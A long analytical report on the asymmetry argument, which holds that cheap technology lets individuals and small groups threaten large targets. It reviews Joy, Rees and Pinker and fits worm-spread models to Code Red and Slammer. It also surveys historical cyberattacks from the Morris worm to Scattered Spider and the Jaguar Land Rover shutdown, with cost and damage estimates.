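# How cheap, widely available computing lets small groups and individuals threaten large targets: the asymmetry argument in catastrophic-risk analysis

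## The argument and where it came from

The asymmetry argument in the study of catastrophic risk is that as powerful technology gets cheaper and spreads, individuals and small groups gain the means to do damage that once took a state. A government can watch a handful of dangerous rivals, bargain with them and threaten to retaliate. Those methods work much less well against thousands or millions of strangers, so the world could become more dangerous even if people became no more inclined to do harm.

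People who worry about engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and, lately, artificial intelligence all use some version of this, often in a single sentence and as if it were obvious. It is really a bundle of claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others. Written out, there are five premises:

1. The cost premise: the means of attack are getting cheaper and reaching more people.
2. The damage premise: with those means, a small actor can do great damage to a large target.
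3. The defence premise: defence does not improve and spread fast enough to cancel the attacker's gain.
4. The severity premise: the damage can reach the scale of catastrophe.
5. The motive premise: among the people who gain the means, some will use them to cause catastrophe.

The conclusion is that cheap, widely available technology raises the risk of catastrophe, because it gives small actors the power to harm large targets.

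By themselves, the premises about cost, damage and defence support only a weaker conclusion about crime and disruption, that small actors can hurt large targets more than they used to. Someone can accept that conclusion and still reject the premise about severity or the one about motive. The argument also works only if "the means" refers to the same thing throughout, so a single technology has to meet all five premises. A kit for breaking into email accounts is cheap and common, but nobody has shown that it can kill a million people, and a weapon that could may be expensive and rare.

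A small actor is an individual, or a group of up to a few dozen people, without a state's money, laboratories or protection. A military hacking unit is not a small actor, however few members it has, and a gang that a government knowingly shelters is a borderline case. A large target is a big company, a public service, an infrastructure network, a state or a whole population.

Catastrophe means harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the breakdown of a society. Disruption, such as lost money, closed offices, and services that stop for days or weeks, is far less severe. Attacks that kill anywhere from a few people to many thousands, in societies that go on functioning, fall between the two. Human extinction is far worse than catastrophe. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, one of the argument's main proponents, makes this last distinction in *Existential Risks*, where he describes a range of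 technological disasters as possibly catastrophic setbacks to civilisation but adds that they "wouldn't wipe us all out". The differences between these levels are easy to underrate. A million deaths is a thousand times a thousand deaths, and the human population is about eight thousand times a million.

### Three things called asymmetry

The word "asymmetry" refers to three differences between an attacker and a target. The first is size, as when one person attacks a hospital system. The second is cost, as when an attack costs the attacker very little and the victim a great deal. The third is difficulty, because an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to close them all.

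These asymmetries often occur together, which is probably why writers conflate them, but they don't have to. When two states of equal size attack each other, each still finds it easier to find one gap in the other's defenses than to close all the gaps in its own. A lone extortionist can spend years and all his savings attacking a bank and get nothing, in which case the difference in size didn't help him. Sometimes a defender can close a whole class of openings with one easy change, which reduces or removes the difference in difficulty. An attack can also do far more damage than it costs without doing much harm overall. One that costs ten dollars and does ten thousand dollars of damage is still a minor crime.

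Most of the evidence about small actors comes from computer security, where many people have had cheap tools for decades, and a few terms from that field recur in this report. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets an outsider do what the owner meant to forbid. An exploit is code or a series of steps that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Malware is software written to harm or take over other people's computers, and a computer virus is malware that copies itself. A patch is a change to a program that removes a vulnerability, but only on the machines whose owners install it. A botnet is a group of hijacked computers that one operator controls remotely, usually without their owners noticing.

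### Joy's essay

The best-known early statement of the argument is Bill Joy's pessimistic essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, which *Wired* magazine published in April 2000. Joy was then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three technologies that he expected to shape the twenty-first: genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter molecule by molecule).

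Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons had required closely guarded information and raw materials so rare that outsiders effectively could not get them. Biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. He argued that the new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". This is about the strongest form of the cost premise. Anyone who has the knowledge can copy it, which implies that the price of a terrible weapon falls towards the price of copying a file.

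Widely available knowledge alone does not explain how one person could do enormous damage, so Joy also relied on self-replication: "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". Damage from ordinary weapons grows with the number of weapons, so great damage requires a large budget. With a weapon that copies itself, the attacker pays only for the first copy, and the rest are made from resources in the surroundings. Thirty doublings turn one copy into about a billion, so if the copying really can run unchecked, the damage no longer depends on the attacker's size.

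Joy's essay also addresses each of the other premises. He rejected the idea of defensive shields against these technologies, partly because he thought the shields would be as dangerous as the threats. The harm he had in mind was human extinction. To illustrate motive, he cited Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, and Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a bereaved molecular biologist releases a disease he made. Joy remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski studied mathematics and not molecular biology. One murderer and one fictional character are weak evidence for a claim about how people in general will behave, but they show that the claim requires a person with both the will and the right training.

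Joy had spent much of 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying was already a familiar problem, and he conceded that the worst it could do there was disable a machine or bring down a network. He feared copying in the physical world. He therefore asserted the severity premise about technologies that in 2000 were mostly prospects, and not about computer networks, where the cost premise had the best record. For instance, he thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost any product, was quite likely within 20 years, but 2020 passed without it. Of the technologies he listed, biology has held up best as a worry about small actors.

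### The reply that Joy had left society out

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote together on technology and organisations, soon answered Joy in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They accused him of tunnel vision, arguing that he had looked at where each technology seemed to be heading and left out everything that societies do in response.

They had many examples of failed forecasts made in the same way. In 1974 nuclear energy experts predicted that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. In the late 1990s genetically modified crops looked certain to spread, but then they met protests, regulators and wary shoppers. The company that had licensed one modified maize, StarLink, for less than a million dollars paid hundreds of millions to deal with contaminated harvests.

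The crop example is a weaker answer to the asymmetry argument than it appears. A seed company needs permits, farmers and customers, so society can slow or stop it at any of these points, but a person preparing an attack in secret needs none of them.

Brown and Duguid made a stronger argument about replication. They pointed out that an organism or device that copies itself depends on its environment, which people can change, as they did with sanitary codes and hand washing. A virus that kills its host too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and human hosts who survive can organise against it. The computer networks that spread a virus also let victims find remedies and let investigators trace the source, and a user under attack can always unplug. This argument directly challenges the defence premise, but it depends on speed, since people have to receive and install a remedy before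 the damage is done.

They were blunter about severity. They accepted that today's technologies might amplify savage acts, but said the gap between that and destroying society as a whole was less like the gap between one and a million than the gap between "one million and infinity". They also warned that exaggerating a threat does harm. They cited Thomas Malthus, whose calculations about population and food helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor in nineteenth-century Britain, and thought inflated fears could similarly harm civil liberties.

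Some of their own forecasts have also proved wrong. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old. That was a fair judgement in 2001, but language models have since made it out of date. Joy did underrate the effect of social response, but that effect is no reason to assume that a technical obstacle will remain.

### Rees on error and terror

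Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, took up the theme in his 2003 book *Our Final Hour* and has returned to it since, usually pairing the words "error" and "terror". In *We Are In Denial About Catastrophic Risks*, Rees (2013) wrote that a few individuals "could, via error or terror, trigger a societal breakdown" too suddenly for governments to contain. In a 2006 lecture, he had said that a global village would have its "global village idiots", and that with such power one of them could be too many. According to the summary in Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (2006), he was thinking less of religious extremists than of people with the mentality of an arsonist or a designer of computer viruses.

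Joy's argument relied on things that copy themselves, while Rees put more weight on the interdependence of modern systems. Electricity grids, air traffic control, finance and just-in-time delivery depend on elaborate networks, and a failure in one place can spread to others. Rees warned that supermarket shelves would be empty within a couple of days of a break in the supply chain. On this account, the threat can grow even if attackers' tools don't improve, because the target has become easier to bring down.

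The word "error" changes the argument more than it seems to. If an accident can cause a catastrophe, the argument no longer needs a premise about motive, and the risk depends on how many people handle dangerous things and how carefully they do it. This strengthens the case for concern in one way, since nobody has to intend harm. It also makes it a different case, because the people most likely to have such an accident work in professional laboratories, often with public money, and many of them are not small actors.

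Rees argued that millions of people would soon be able to misuse biotechnology as they can already misuse computers, without any special facility. The comparison gives some support to the motive premise, because people wrote computer viruses that hurt strangers even though they earned nothing from it. But willingness to crash a stranger's computer is poor evidence of willingness to kill him. Rees doubted that groups with definite political aims would release a disease, since they could not predict where it would spread. He worried about the loner who thinks there are too many humans and does not care which of them die.

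By the 2010s others were working on the same problem. Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the legal site *Lawfare*, was writing a book about it with Gabriella Blum, a law professor at Harvard, and recommended a video of one of Rees's talks as a brief statement of their subject. Wittes (2013), in *Lord Martin Rees on New Technological Threats*, described that subject as the spread of "radically-empowering technologies to small groups and individuals". The book, *The Future of Violence*, came out in 2015. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the idea a more abstract form in his "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some discoveries would by default devastate any civilisation that made them.

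### A wager on a million casualties

Rees also bet money on this risk through Long Bets, a website for public wagers. He predicted that one incident of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in the space of six months, and that those six months would begin by the end of 2020. He argued that by then thousands or even millions of people could cause a biological disaster. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both parties to the bet, quotes the rest of Rees's reasoning, including a fear of "individual weirdos with the mindset of the people who now design computer viruses".

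The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of Rees's bet in 2017. The stake was $400, with the winnings to go to charity, and the terms excluded natural pandemics, according to the two men's joint account, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Pinker argued that people have an incentive to be pessimistic, because others regard pessimists as serious and optimists as naive. He also argued from base rates that a very specific kind of disaster that has never happened probably won't happen in a given window.

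Covid-19 then easily passed the threshold of a million casualties. Rees would win if the virus had escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker would win if it had jumped from animals to people. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, but Rees and Pinker agreed that they could not rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they postponed settling the bet.

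In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not, Ridley reports. The criterion came from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). The condition was not met, so Pinker won.

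Pinker did not treat winning as much of a vindication. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) wrote to *The Spectator* that winning "does not resolve the scientific question". He had told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, which meant he thought the loser had probably been right. The question is still open. In June 2025 the head of the World Health Organization said that all hypotheses had to remain under consideration (WHO, 2025). Members of the organisation's expert group have since written in *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that certainty will require more data.

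The wager is weak evidence about small actors, whatever scientists conclude about the pandemic's origin. A leak from Wuhan would have been an accident at a large, state-backed institute, which has almost nothing to do with cheap means in private hands. Four years without a disaster of the kind Rees bet on would not have refuted him either. If the chance of one were 5% a year, which would be alarming, the chance of getting through 2017 to 2020 without one would still be about 81% (0.95⁴). A bet over so short a period can count against the view that disaster is imminent, but it can't distinguish a yearly risk of 5% from a yearly risk of almost nothing.

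### From knowledge to skill

The more useful result of the bet is an argument Pinker made along the way. Few people want senseless destruction, he said, and fewer still could cause it, because that small number must be multiplied by the share who have the "knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline" needed to make a superbug. Pinker's case in the joint article also includes the points that lone geniuses rarely pull off technical feats and that complex plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance.

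Joy wrote that knowledge alone would be enough for individuals to cause mass destruction. A great deal of technical knowledge has since become free to anyone with an internet connection, but individuals have not used it to cause mass destruction. This is a better answer to Joy than any argument about the pace of technology. One explanation is that reading about a task does not make a person able to do it. Practical skill takes years to acquire, and most people who put in those years have jobs, colleagues and other interests that make them unlikely to attempt mass destruction.

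Rees already listed artificial intelligence among his worries when he promoted his 2018 book *On the Future*. According to an interview excerpted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, nobody can set off an atom bomb in a kitchen, but a person can launch cyberattacks, create new viruses or tamper with AI. Since then, AI systems have become able to do skilled work for whoever uses them. If skill was the remaining barrier, these systems lower it.

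Pinker's multiplication shows how much could depend on the share of would-be attackers who are capable. If, to use invented numbers, a thousand people in the world want to cause a catastrophe and one in a thousand of them has the ability, there is one capable attacker. A tool that raises the share to one in a hundred makes that ten, even though nobody's intentions have changed. The same tool might also weaken defection, the other safeguard on Pinker's list. In a plot that needs a dozen specialists, any of them might lose their nerve or go to the police, but a plotter who can hand their work to software does not have to recruit them.

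## Why an attack can cost far less than the damage it does

Joy expected the price of a terrible weapon to fall towards the price of copying a file. A software attack tool is a file, so anyone who has one can copy it for almost nothing. But an attack has two other costs. The first is developing the tool, which means finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit for it and testing the result. The second is running it, which takes computers, network connections and, in most crimes, the working hours of the people who break in, bargain with the victim and hide the money.

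Cheap computing has nearly eliminated the cost of copying an attack and has lowered the cost of the machines needed to run it. It has reduced the cost of developing the attack much less. Programs that search for flaws automatically do use a lot of processor time, but for most of the history of computer security the scarce input was skilled people's attention, which faster chips don't increase. Cheap computing therefore supports the cost premise mostly by making existing attacks cheap to reuse.

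### The price of computation

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares the cost of computing on machines going back to the nineteenth century with the cost of a clerk working by hand. A million standard computations took the clerk about 278 hours and cost roughly $500 in 2006 money. By 2006 a computer did them for about $6 × 10⁻¹¹, so the price had fallen by a factor of around seven trillion. Almost all of that fall came after the mid-1940s. Computing on a typical calculating machine of 1900 to 1939 still cost about a fifth as much as using the clerk.

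The fall in computing prices has since slowed. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that computing on ordinary processors became about a hundred times cheaper between 2000 and 2022, but nearly all of the improvement came before 2015. Converted into ordinary percentages, their averages show the price falling by about 36% a year up to 2005, 19% a year over the next decade and 3% a year after that. The benchmarks behind these averages differ widely, and one shows the price rising after 2015. Graphics chips, which most AI systems run on, kept getting cheaper by about 17% a year.

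Some computing prices have risen lately. A one-year contract for an H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The cloud company Nebius also raised its price for ordinary processors by 25% in October 2026, but only to $0.015 an hour for one virtual processor (a rented share of a chip), based on figures in TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. At that rate, a thousand of them cost $15 an hour, before memory and other extras. The shortage of AI chips may matter to an attacker who needs large AI models, but most others won't notice it.

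Computing was seldom an attacker's main expense, so a hundredfold fall in its price doesn't make attacks a hundred times cheaper. The fall probably mattered more for its effect on targets. Cheap processors went into offices, hospitals, cameras and cars, and their owners connected them to one another. This gave attackers more machines to attack and to use in other attacks.

### How the means reach small actors

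The simplest way for an attacker to keep costs down is to copy existing tools. Many are free, and many of those are legal because administrators use them to inspect and control their own networks. They work just as well on other people's networks. An attacker who needs more computing power than he owns can rent it by the hour.

People can also buy attacks as a service. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a website or connection with so much traffic that legitimate users can't get through. Websites have sold these attacks since at least 2005, and the customer only has to fill in a web form. Subscriptions start at a few dollars, and about $20 buys a month of unlimited use, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of the effects of a police campaign against such sites. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) traced hundreds of thousands of attacks a year to services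 with thousands of customers.

These attacks are cheap partly because they are weak. They typically last five to ten minutes, and they can clog a home connection or an unprotected server but often can't shut down a major site. For $20, a small actor can usually hurt only a small target.

Subscriptions for more harmful software cost more, though still less than many people spend on a phone. In 2022, malware that steals passwords from infected computers cost $75 a week, or $125 to $200 a month, according to *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023).

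Hijacked machines are cheaper still, because their owners pay for the hardware, electricity and connection. The security researcher Juan Caballero and his colleagues studied "pay-per-install" services, which put a client's malware on computers that criminals have already broken into. Around 2011, these services charged from $7 per thousand computers in Asia (less than a cent each) to $180 per thousand in the United States and parts of Europe (18 cents each).

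Ransomware, which is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key, is often available on commission. *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes how the developers of one such program, LockBit, lease it to "affiliates", who carry out the intrusions and hand over a share of the profits. The affiliate needs little money up front, and the developers recover the development cost from many attacks. If the software had cost $1 million to develop (an invented figure), that would be under $600 for each of the roughly 1,700 LockBit attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023. Labour adds to the cost of each attack, because an affiliate still has to carry out the intrusion, usually in several stages.

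These price lists show that criminal services are cheap, but they can't establish that prices are falling, because they cover different products in different years. Most small customers also depend on a larger business, with developers, servers and a reputation to protect, and they lose their cheap means of attack if the police close it. Nor can a would-be criminal buy everything he needs. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) conservatively estimated that cybercrime products on anonymous online markets earned at least $15 million from 2011 to 2017, or about $2 million a year. It concluded that the sale of ready-made components was "a spottier phenomenon than previously assumed". Low revenue is compatible with a lot of harm, because the products cost so little and commission deals like LockBit's need not pass through these markets. Still, $2 million a year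 seems too little for a vast market where anyone can buy a complete attack.

### Why reach does not grow with effort

The most basic reason one piece of work can compromise thousands of organisations is that so many of them run the same software. If a million firms use the same program, a flaw in it exposes all of them, and the exploit takes no longer to write than it would for a program with ten users. Low prices alone wouldn't let one person threaten a large target, because an attacker who had to break into each system separately would be limited in the same way as a burglar with free tools, who still has to visit each house.

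Rees's point about interdependence also applies to suppliers. A company that provides updates, payroll or hosting to thousands of customers often has trusted access to their systems, so an attacker who breaks into the supplier may not need to break into each customer separately. NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017, first spread through the update system of a single Ukrainian accounting program.

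Copying can also happen without the attacker. A worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine across a network without anyone having to open a file. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a simple equation to the spread of Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001:

di/dt = K·i·(1−i)

Here t is time and i is the proportion of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, so di/dt is the rate at which that proportion grows. K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine infects per unit of time at the start, when almost all the others are uninfected. The factor (1−i) is the proportion still uninfected. When half of the vulnerable machines have the worm, half of those that each copy finds are already infected, so it infects new machines at half its original rate.

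The equation follows from counting. If there are N vulnerable machines, N·i of them are infected and searching, and each one infects K·(1−i) new machines per unit of time. Multiplying the two gives the number of new infections, and dividing by N gives the equation. Its solution is an S-shaped curve:

i = e^(K(t−T)) / (1 + e^(K(t−T)))

T is the moment when half of the vulnerable machines are infected. Well before T, growth is almost exponential, and the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2/K, or about 0.69/K. After T, the number levels off because fewer vulnerable machines are left to infect. Epidemiologists use the same logistic curve for simple epidemics. It assumes that the worm picks addresses at random, that all infected machines search equally fast, and that nobody patches or unplugs anything during the outbreak.

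The attacker's effort affects only the starting value of i. K depends on how fast an infected machine can search and on how common the flaw is, since a random search finds a common flaw sooner. Code Red's K was about 1.8 per hour in July 2001 but only about 0.7 when the same worm revived on 1 August. Because the code hadn't changed, Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little less than 40% of its July level.

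### Slammer

The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a vulnerability in Microsoft's database software. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the outbreak mostly from monitors on unused blocks of internet addresses, where almost any incoming traffic is suspicious. They counted about 75,000 infected machines, which they considered a minimum, and found that the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Early on, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second.

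Those numbers give a rough estimate of K. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so if 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines, a random guess hit one about once in 57,000 tries. At 4,000 tries a second, a copy found a victim about every 14 seconds, which makes K about 4.2 per minute and the doubling time about 10 seconds.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), the researchers' preliminary report, put K higher, at 7 per minute, give or take 1, and the doubling time at 8.5 seconds. These two figures don't quite agree, because with K at 7 the model gives a doubling time of about 6 seconds. The 8.5 seconds looks like 60 divided by 7, which is the time one copy needs to find one victim and doesn't account for victims searching too. A K of 7 would also imply about 125,000 vulnerable machines, which is quite possible given that 75,000 was a minimum. Either way,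 the number of infected machines was doubling several times a minute.

With the lower value of K, a worm that starts on one machine reaches half of the 75,000 in about 2.7 minutes and 90% of them in about 3.2. The real outbreak followed this curve at first, then fell behind it. At full speed, 75,000 copies would have tried 300 million addresses a second, but the actual rate levelled off at a little over 55 million after about three minutes because the worm's own traffic had clogged the networks it was spreading through.

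Suppose the attacker had made ten times the effort and released Slammer on ten machines at once. In the model, the worm would have reached any given number of victims about 33 seconds sooner (ln 10/K), but the final number would have been the same.

Slammer's author doesn't seem to have spent much effort on it. The worm was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. Moore and colleagues found that much of it came from a published exploit, and they judged the programming decent but unremarkable, with mistakes in the part that generated addresses. Microsoft had issued a patch about six months before the worm appeared. The researchers found very few clues to who wrote Slammer, so nobody can be sure that a small actor was responsible, but nothing in it required more than one competent programmer.

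Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone cut off many sites and led to cancelled flights, cash machine failures and trouble with the terminals that emergency call-takers used in Bellevue, Washington. Many administrators blocked the traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but came far too late to stop the infection. Moore and colleagues thought that a destructive version, or one aimed at more widespread software, would probably have been far worse. That is plausible, but Slammer itself showed that an attack could spread very widely at negligible cost, and the damage it caused was disruption.

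### The loss-to-cost ratio

The loss-to-cost ratio is the loss an attack causes divided by what the attacker spent on it. Suppose someone pays $20, a realistic price, for a month of denial-of-service attacks and keeps a small online shop offline long enough to lose $4,000 in sales, a figure invented for this example. The ratio is 4,000/20, or 200.

The ratio also depends heavily on which costs are counted. If the attacker spent four hours on the job and could have earned $25 an hour elsewhere, his cost was $120 and the ratio drops to 33. If he had to spend four hours on each of ten shops to find one without protection, his cost was $1,020 and the ratio is about 4. People usually calculate such ratios for famous attacks and leave out the attacker's time, other attackers' failed attempts, and whatever somebody else spent on making the tool. Leaving out the cost of making the tool is reasonable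 when estimating what a small actor can afford, but it understates the total cost to everyone involved.

Estimates of the damage are less reliable than estimates of the attacker's costs. Many victims keep quiet, and companies that sell protection have a reason to publish large numbers. Some of a shop's lost sales are only delayed or go to a competitor, so the shop loses more than society does. A ransom is a transfer from victim to criminal, and it leaves out the cost of closed offices and rebuilt systems. Surveys can also be badly wrong. If 2,000 firms answer on behalf of 2 million, each answer stands for a thousand firms, so one firm that mistakenly reports a loss of $10 million adds $10 billion to the national total.

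That last problem is hard to manage because losses vary widely in size. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collects figures for LockBit, whose American victims paid about $91 million over those 1,700 or so attacks. The average was $53,000 per attack, but the largest demands ran to tens of millions. A single payment of $10 million would equal the takings from about 190 average attacks. These figures are for ransoms, which are easier to count than total losses, but there is good reason to expect total losses to be at least as uneven.

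Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are rare but account for much of the total. In the simplest version, the Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds some amount x is proportional to x^(−α), and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, the largest 1% of events account for 10% of all losses. If α is 1.2, they account for about 46%. (These values of α are illustrative.) With a tail that heavy, the typical attack is a poor guide to the average loss. An analyst who studies a few quiet years will estimate the average far too low, and one who studies the year of NotPetya will probably estimate it far too high.

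The attacks that account for most of the damage cost far less than the damage they do, but this may well be false of most attacks. The asymmetry argument depends on the large attacks, which are also the ones we have the least data on. We can't assume that a curve fitted to thousands of ordinary financial losses also holds for events that kill people.

### What stays expensive, and what leaks

A sceptic of the cost premise can accept all the prices given so far but object that they are for old or crude tools. Undiscovered flaws in carefully patched software have cost much more, at least until AI systems began to do some of the searching. Brokers have publicly offered more than a million dollars for a reliable way into an up-to-date phone. An attack designed for one target also requires research on that target. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant,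 relied on detailed knowledge of the plant's machinery, and most accounts attribute it to two governments. If the attacks that could do the worst damage are all of this kind, the low cost of copying software is irrelevant.

The usual reply is that expensive tools spread beyond the people who paid for them. An exploit developed by the US National Security Agency leaked in 2017, and within months both WannaCry and NotPetya were using it. On a smaller scale, Slammer's author had already built on somebody else's published exploit. A small actor who can't afford to develop such a tool often only has to wait for it to leak or be published.

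An attacker who waits for an exploit to become public can use it on fewer machines every month, because the software's maker can then issue a patch. Relying on this too heavily is risky, since at least 75,000 machines still lacked the patch against Slammer six months after its release.

The reply is weakest for tailored attacks. Stuxnet's code escaped too, and security researchers took it apart, but the part that wrecked the centrifuges was written for one specific arrangement of equipment. A leaked exploit can get an attacker into any system that shares the flaw, but to cause physical damage at a particular plant, the attacker must also learn how that plant works, then repeat much of that work for the next one.

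## What cyber incidents show about small attackers

Small actors have had cheap ways to attack large computer networks since the late 1980s, so the damage premise can be tested against a long record. The same facts matter for each incident: how many people carried it out, what resources they had, who made their tools, what they hit, what it cost and according to whom, whether anyone died, and how long recovery took. AI played no important part in the main cases in this section.

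### From a student's worm to rented ransomware

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm he had written himself, the first to disrupt the internet on a large scale. It got into machines through flaws in standard mail and directory programs and by guessing weak passwords, and it had no instructions to delete anything. Each copy checked whether the machine was already infected. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their machines falsely report an infection, so he made it install itself one time in seven regardless. This was far too often, and machines slowed severely as copies accumulated. Most sites recovered within days.

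The usual figure for the Morris worm, 6,000 infected machines or a tenth of the internet, began as a guess. Morris's friend Paul Graham, who was present, recalls that someone estimated that 60,000 computers were online and guessed that the worm had infected 10% of them. Estimates of the damage ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

In February 2000 Michael Calce, a 15-year-old from the Montreal area who called himself Mafiaboy, knocked Yahoo offline for about three hours, then flooded eBay, Amazon, CNN and other sites with traffic over the next few days. He used other people's attack programs and hijacked computers, many of them at universities. People tend to repeat the consultancy Yankee Group's damage estimate of $1.2 billion, but most of that was a fall in the share prices of the companies he attacked, which is a poor measure of what a few hours' outage costs. The prosecutor reportedly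 gave the court a figure of about $7.5 million.

Three American men aged about 20 built the Mirai botnet in 2016. Their malware searched the internet for cameras, routers and video recorders whose owners had never changed the factory password, and tried about 60 common combinations of username and password on each. At its peak, the botnet controlled around 600,000 devices. The three were involved in a rivalry between companies that hosted servers for the game Minecraft, and they used the botnet to knock competitors offline before one of them published the code.

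Within weeks, other people used a Mirai botnet to attack Dyn, a company that handled address lookups for many large websites. On 21 October 2016, Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and many other sites were unreachable for large numbers of users, on and off for most of the day. One of the attackers, who was under 18 at the time, later pleaded guilty. He and the others had been trying to take Sony's PlayStation network offline, and the other sites were affected because they also used Dyn. Sony estimated its lost revenue at about $2.7 million.

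Colonial Pipeline carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 criminals got into its business systems through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. They used DarkSide, a ransomware service that, like LockBit, took a share of each ransom. The company shut down the pipeline because it didn't know how far the intruders had got, though investigators found no sign that they had reached the systems that run the pumps. Thousands of filling stations ran dry, partly because motorists panicked. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin and restarted the pipeline after five days. The Justice Department later recovered most of the bitcoin. The attack is a borderline case of a small actor because nobody has established how many people took part, and DarkSide seems to have operated from Russia, where the authorities tolerated such gangs.

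### Teenagers on the telephone

Lapsus$, a loose group of mostly teenagers in Britain and Brazil, broke into Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft and other large companies in 2021 and 2022. Its members bought stolen passwords, took over phone numbers, bribed employees, and sent people login requests until somebody tapped "approve". They wrote little malware. One teenage member, Arion Kurtaj, broke into the games company Rockstar from a hotel room while on bail, using the hotel television, an Amazon streaming stick and a phone. Rockstar told the court that the intrusion had cost it $5 million and taken thousands of hours of staff time. The company continued to make games afterwards.

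Scattered Spider used similar methods and did more damage. *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) describes it as an English-speaking group known for impersonating employees to talk IT help desks into granting access. Its 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts cost an estimated $100 million (Martin, 2026, *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*).

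In April 2025 the group hit the British retailers Marks & Spencer (M&S) and Co-op. It used the tools of a ransomware service called DragonForce instead of making its own, according to the IET, the British engineers' institution. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which the insurance industry set up to assess cyber incidents affecting Britain, put the total cost at £270 million to £440 million, according to Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a 'Category 2 cyber hurricane', say UK experts*. M&S's own forecast was £300 million before insurance and savings, according to ITPro's *Financial impact of cyber attacks on UK retailers laid bare*. That is about a third of M&S's profit the year before.

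The Centre's estimate is more careful than most. The Centre counted only part of the drop in sales, because M&S could sell some of its stock later and ordered less from suppliers in the meantime. Analysts also had spending data. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* reports that daily spending fell by an average of 22% at M&S while its online shop was closed and 11% at Co-op over the first 30 days.

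In July 2025 police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over these attacks. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) identifies two of them as Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair. Both have since gone to prison for a different attack, on Transport for London (TfL), the city's public transport operator. Their convictions therefore don't establish who attacked the retailers, but they are an unusually good source on what two teenagers can do, because a judge examined the evidence.

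Flowers had just turned 17 and Jubair was 18 when they broke into Transport for London's network over four days in 2024. They had help from people the police never identified. The National Crime Agency found that Flowers had used an online tool that sold stolen logins, and that the pair talked over Telegram. Both men were later sentenced to five and a half years.

Transport for London (TfL) stopped the attackers only by cutting off remote access and disconnecting itself from the internet. Repairs cost around £25 million, not counting protection against future attacks, according to the sentencing remarks in *R v Flowers and Jubair* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). The National Crime Agency puts losses and recovery costs at £29 million. It says the attack put 148 systems out of action and 27,000 staff had to visit an office to reset their passwords. CTV News reported that the attack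 exposed contact details for about seven million customers but did not affect transport.

Prosecutors also suggested that the damage could have reached £56 billion if the pair had closed the network. The judge called this "a highly speculative exercise based upon consequences which neither occurred nor were intended". The National Crime Agency still repeated the figure on the day of sentencing. It is nearly 2,000 times the loss that TfL reported, so anyone who saw only the larger number would get a very different idea of what the two teenagers had done.

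### The doubtful case of Jaguar Land Rover

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its computer systems after attackers broke into them at the end of August 2025, and its factories stopped for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) estimated that the attack cost Britain £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion), spread over more than 5,000 organisations. It thought this was the most economically damaging cyber event in the country's history. Most of the organisations were suppliers and dealers whose own computers were unaffected.

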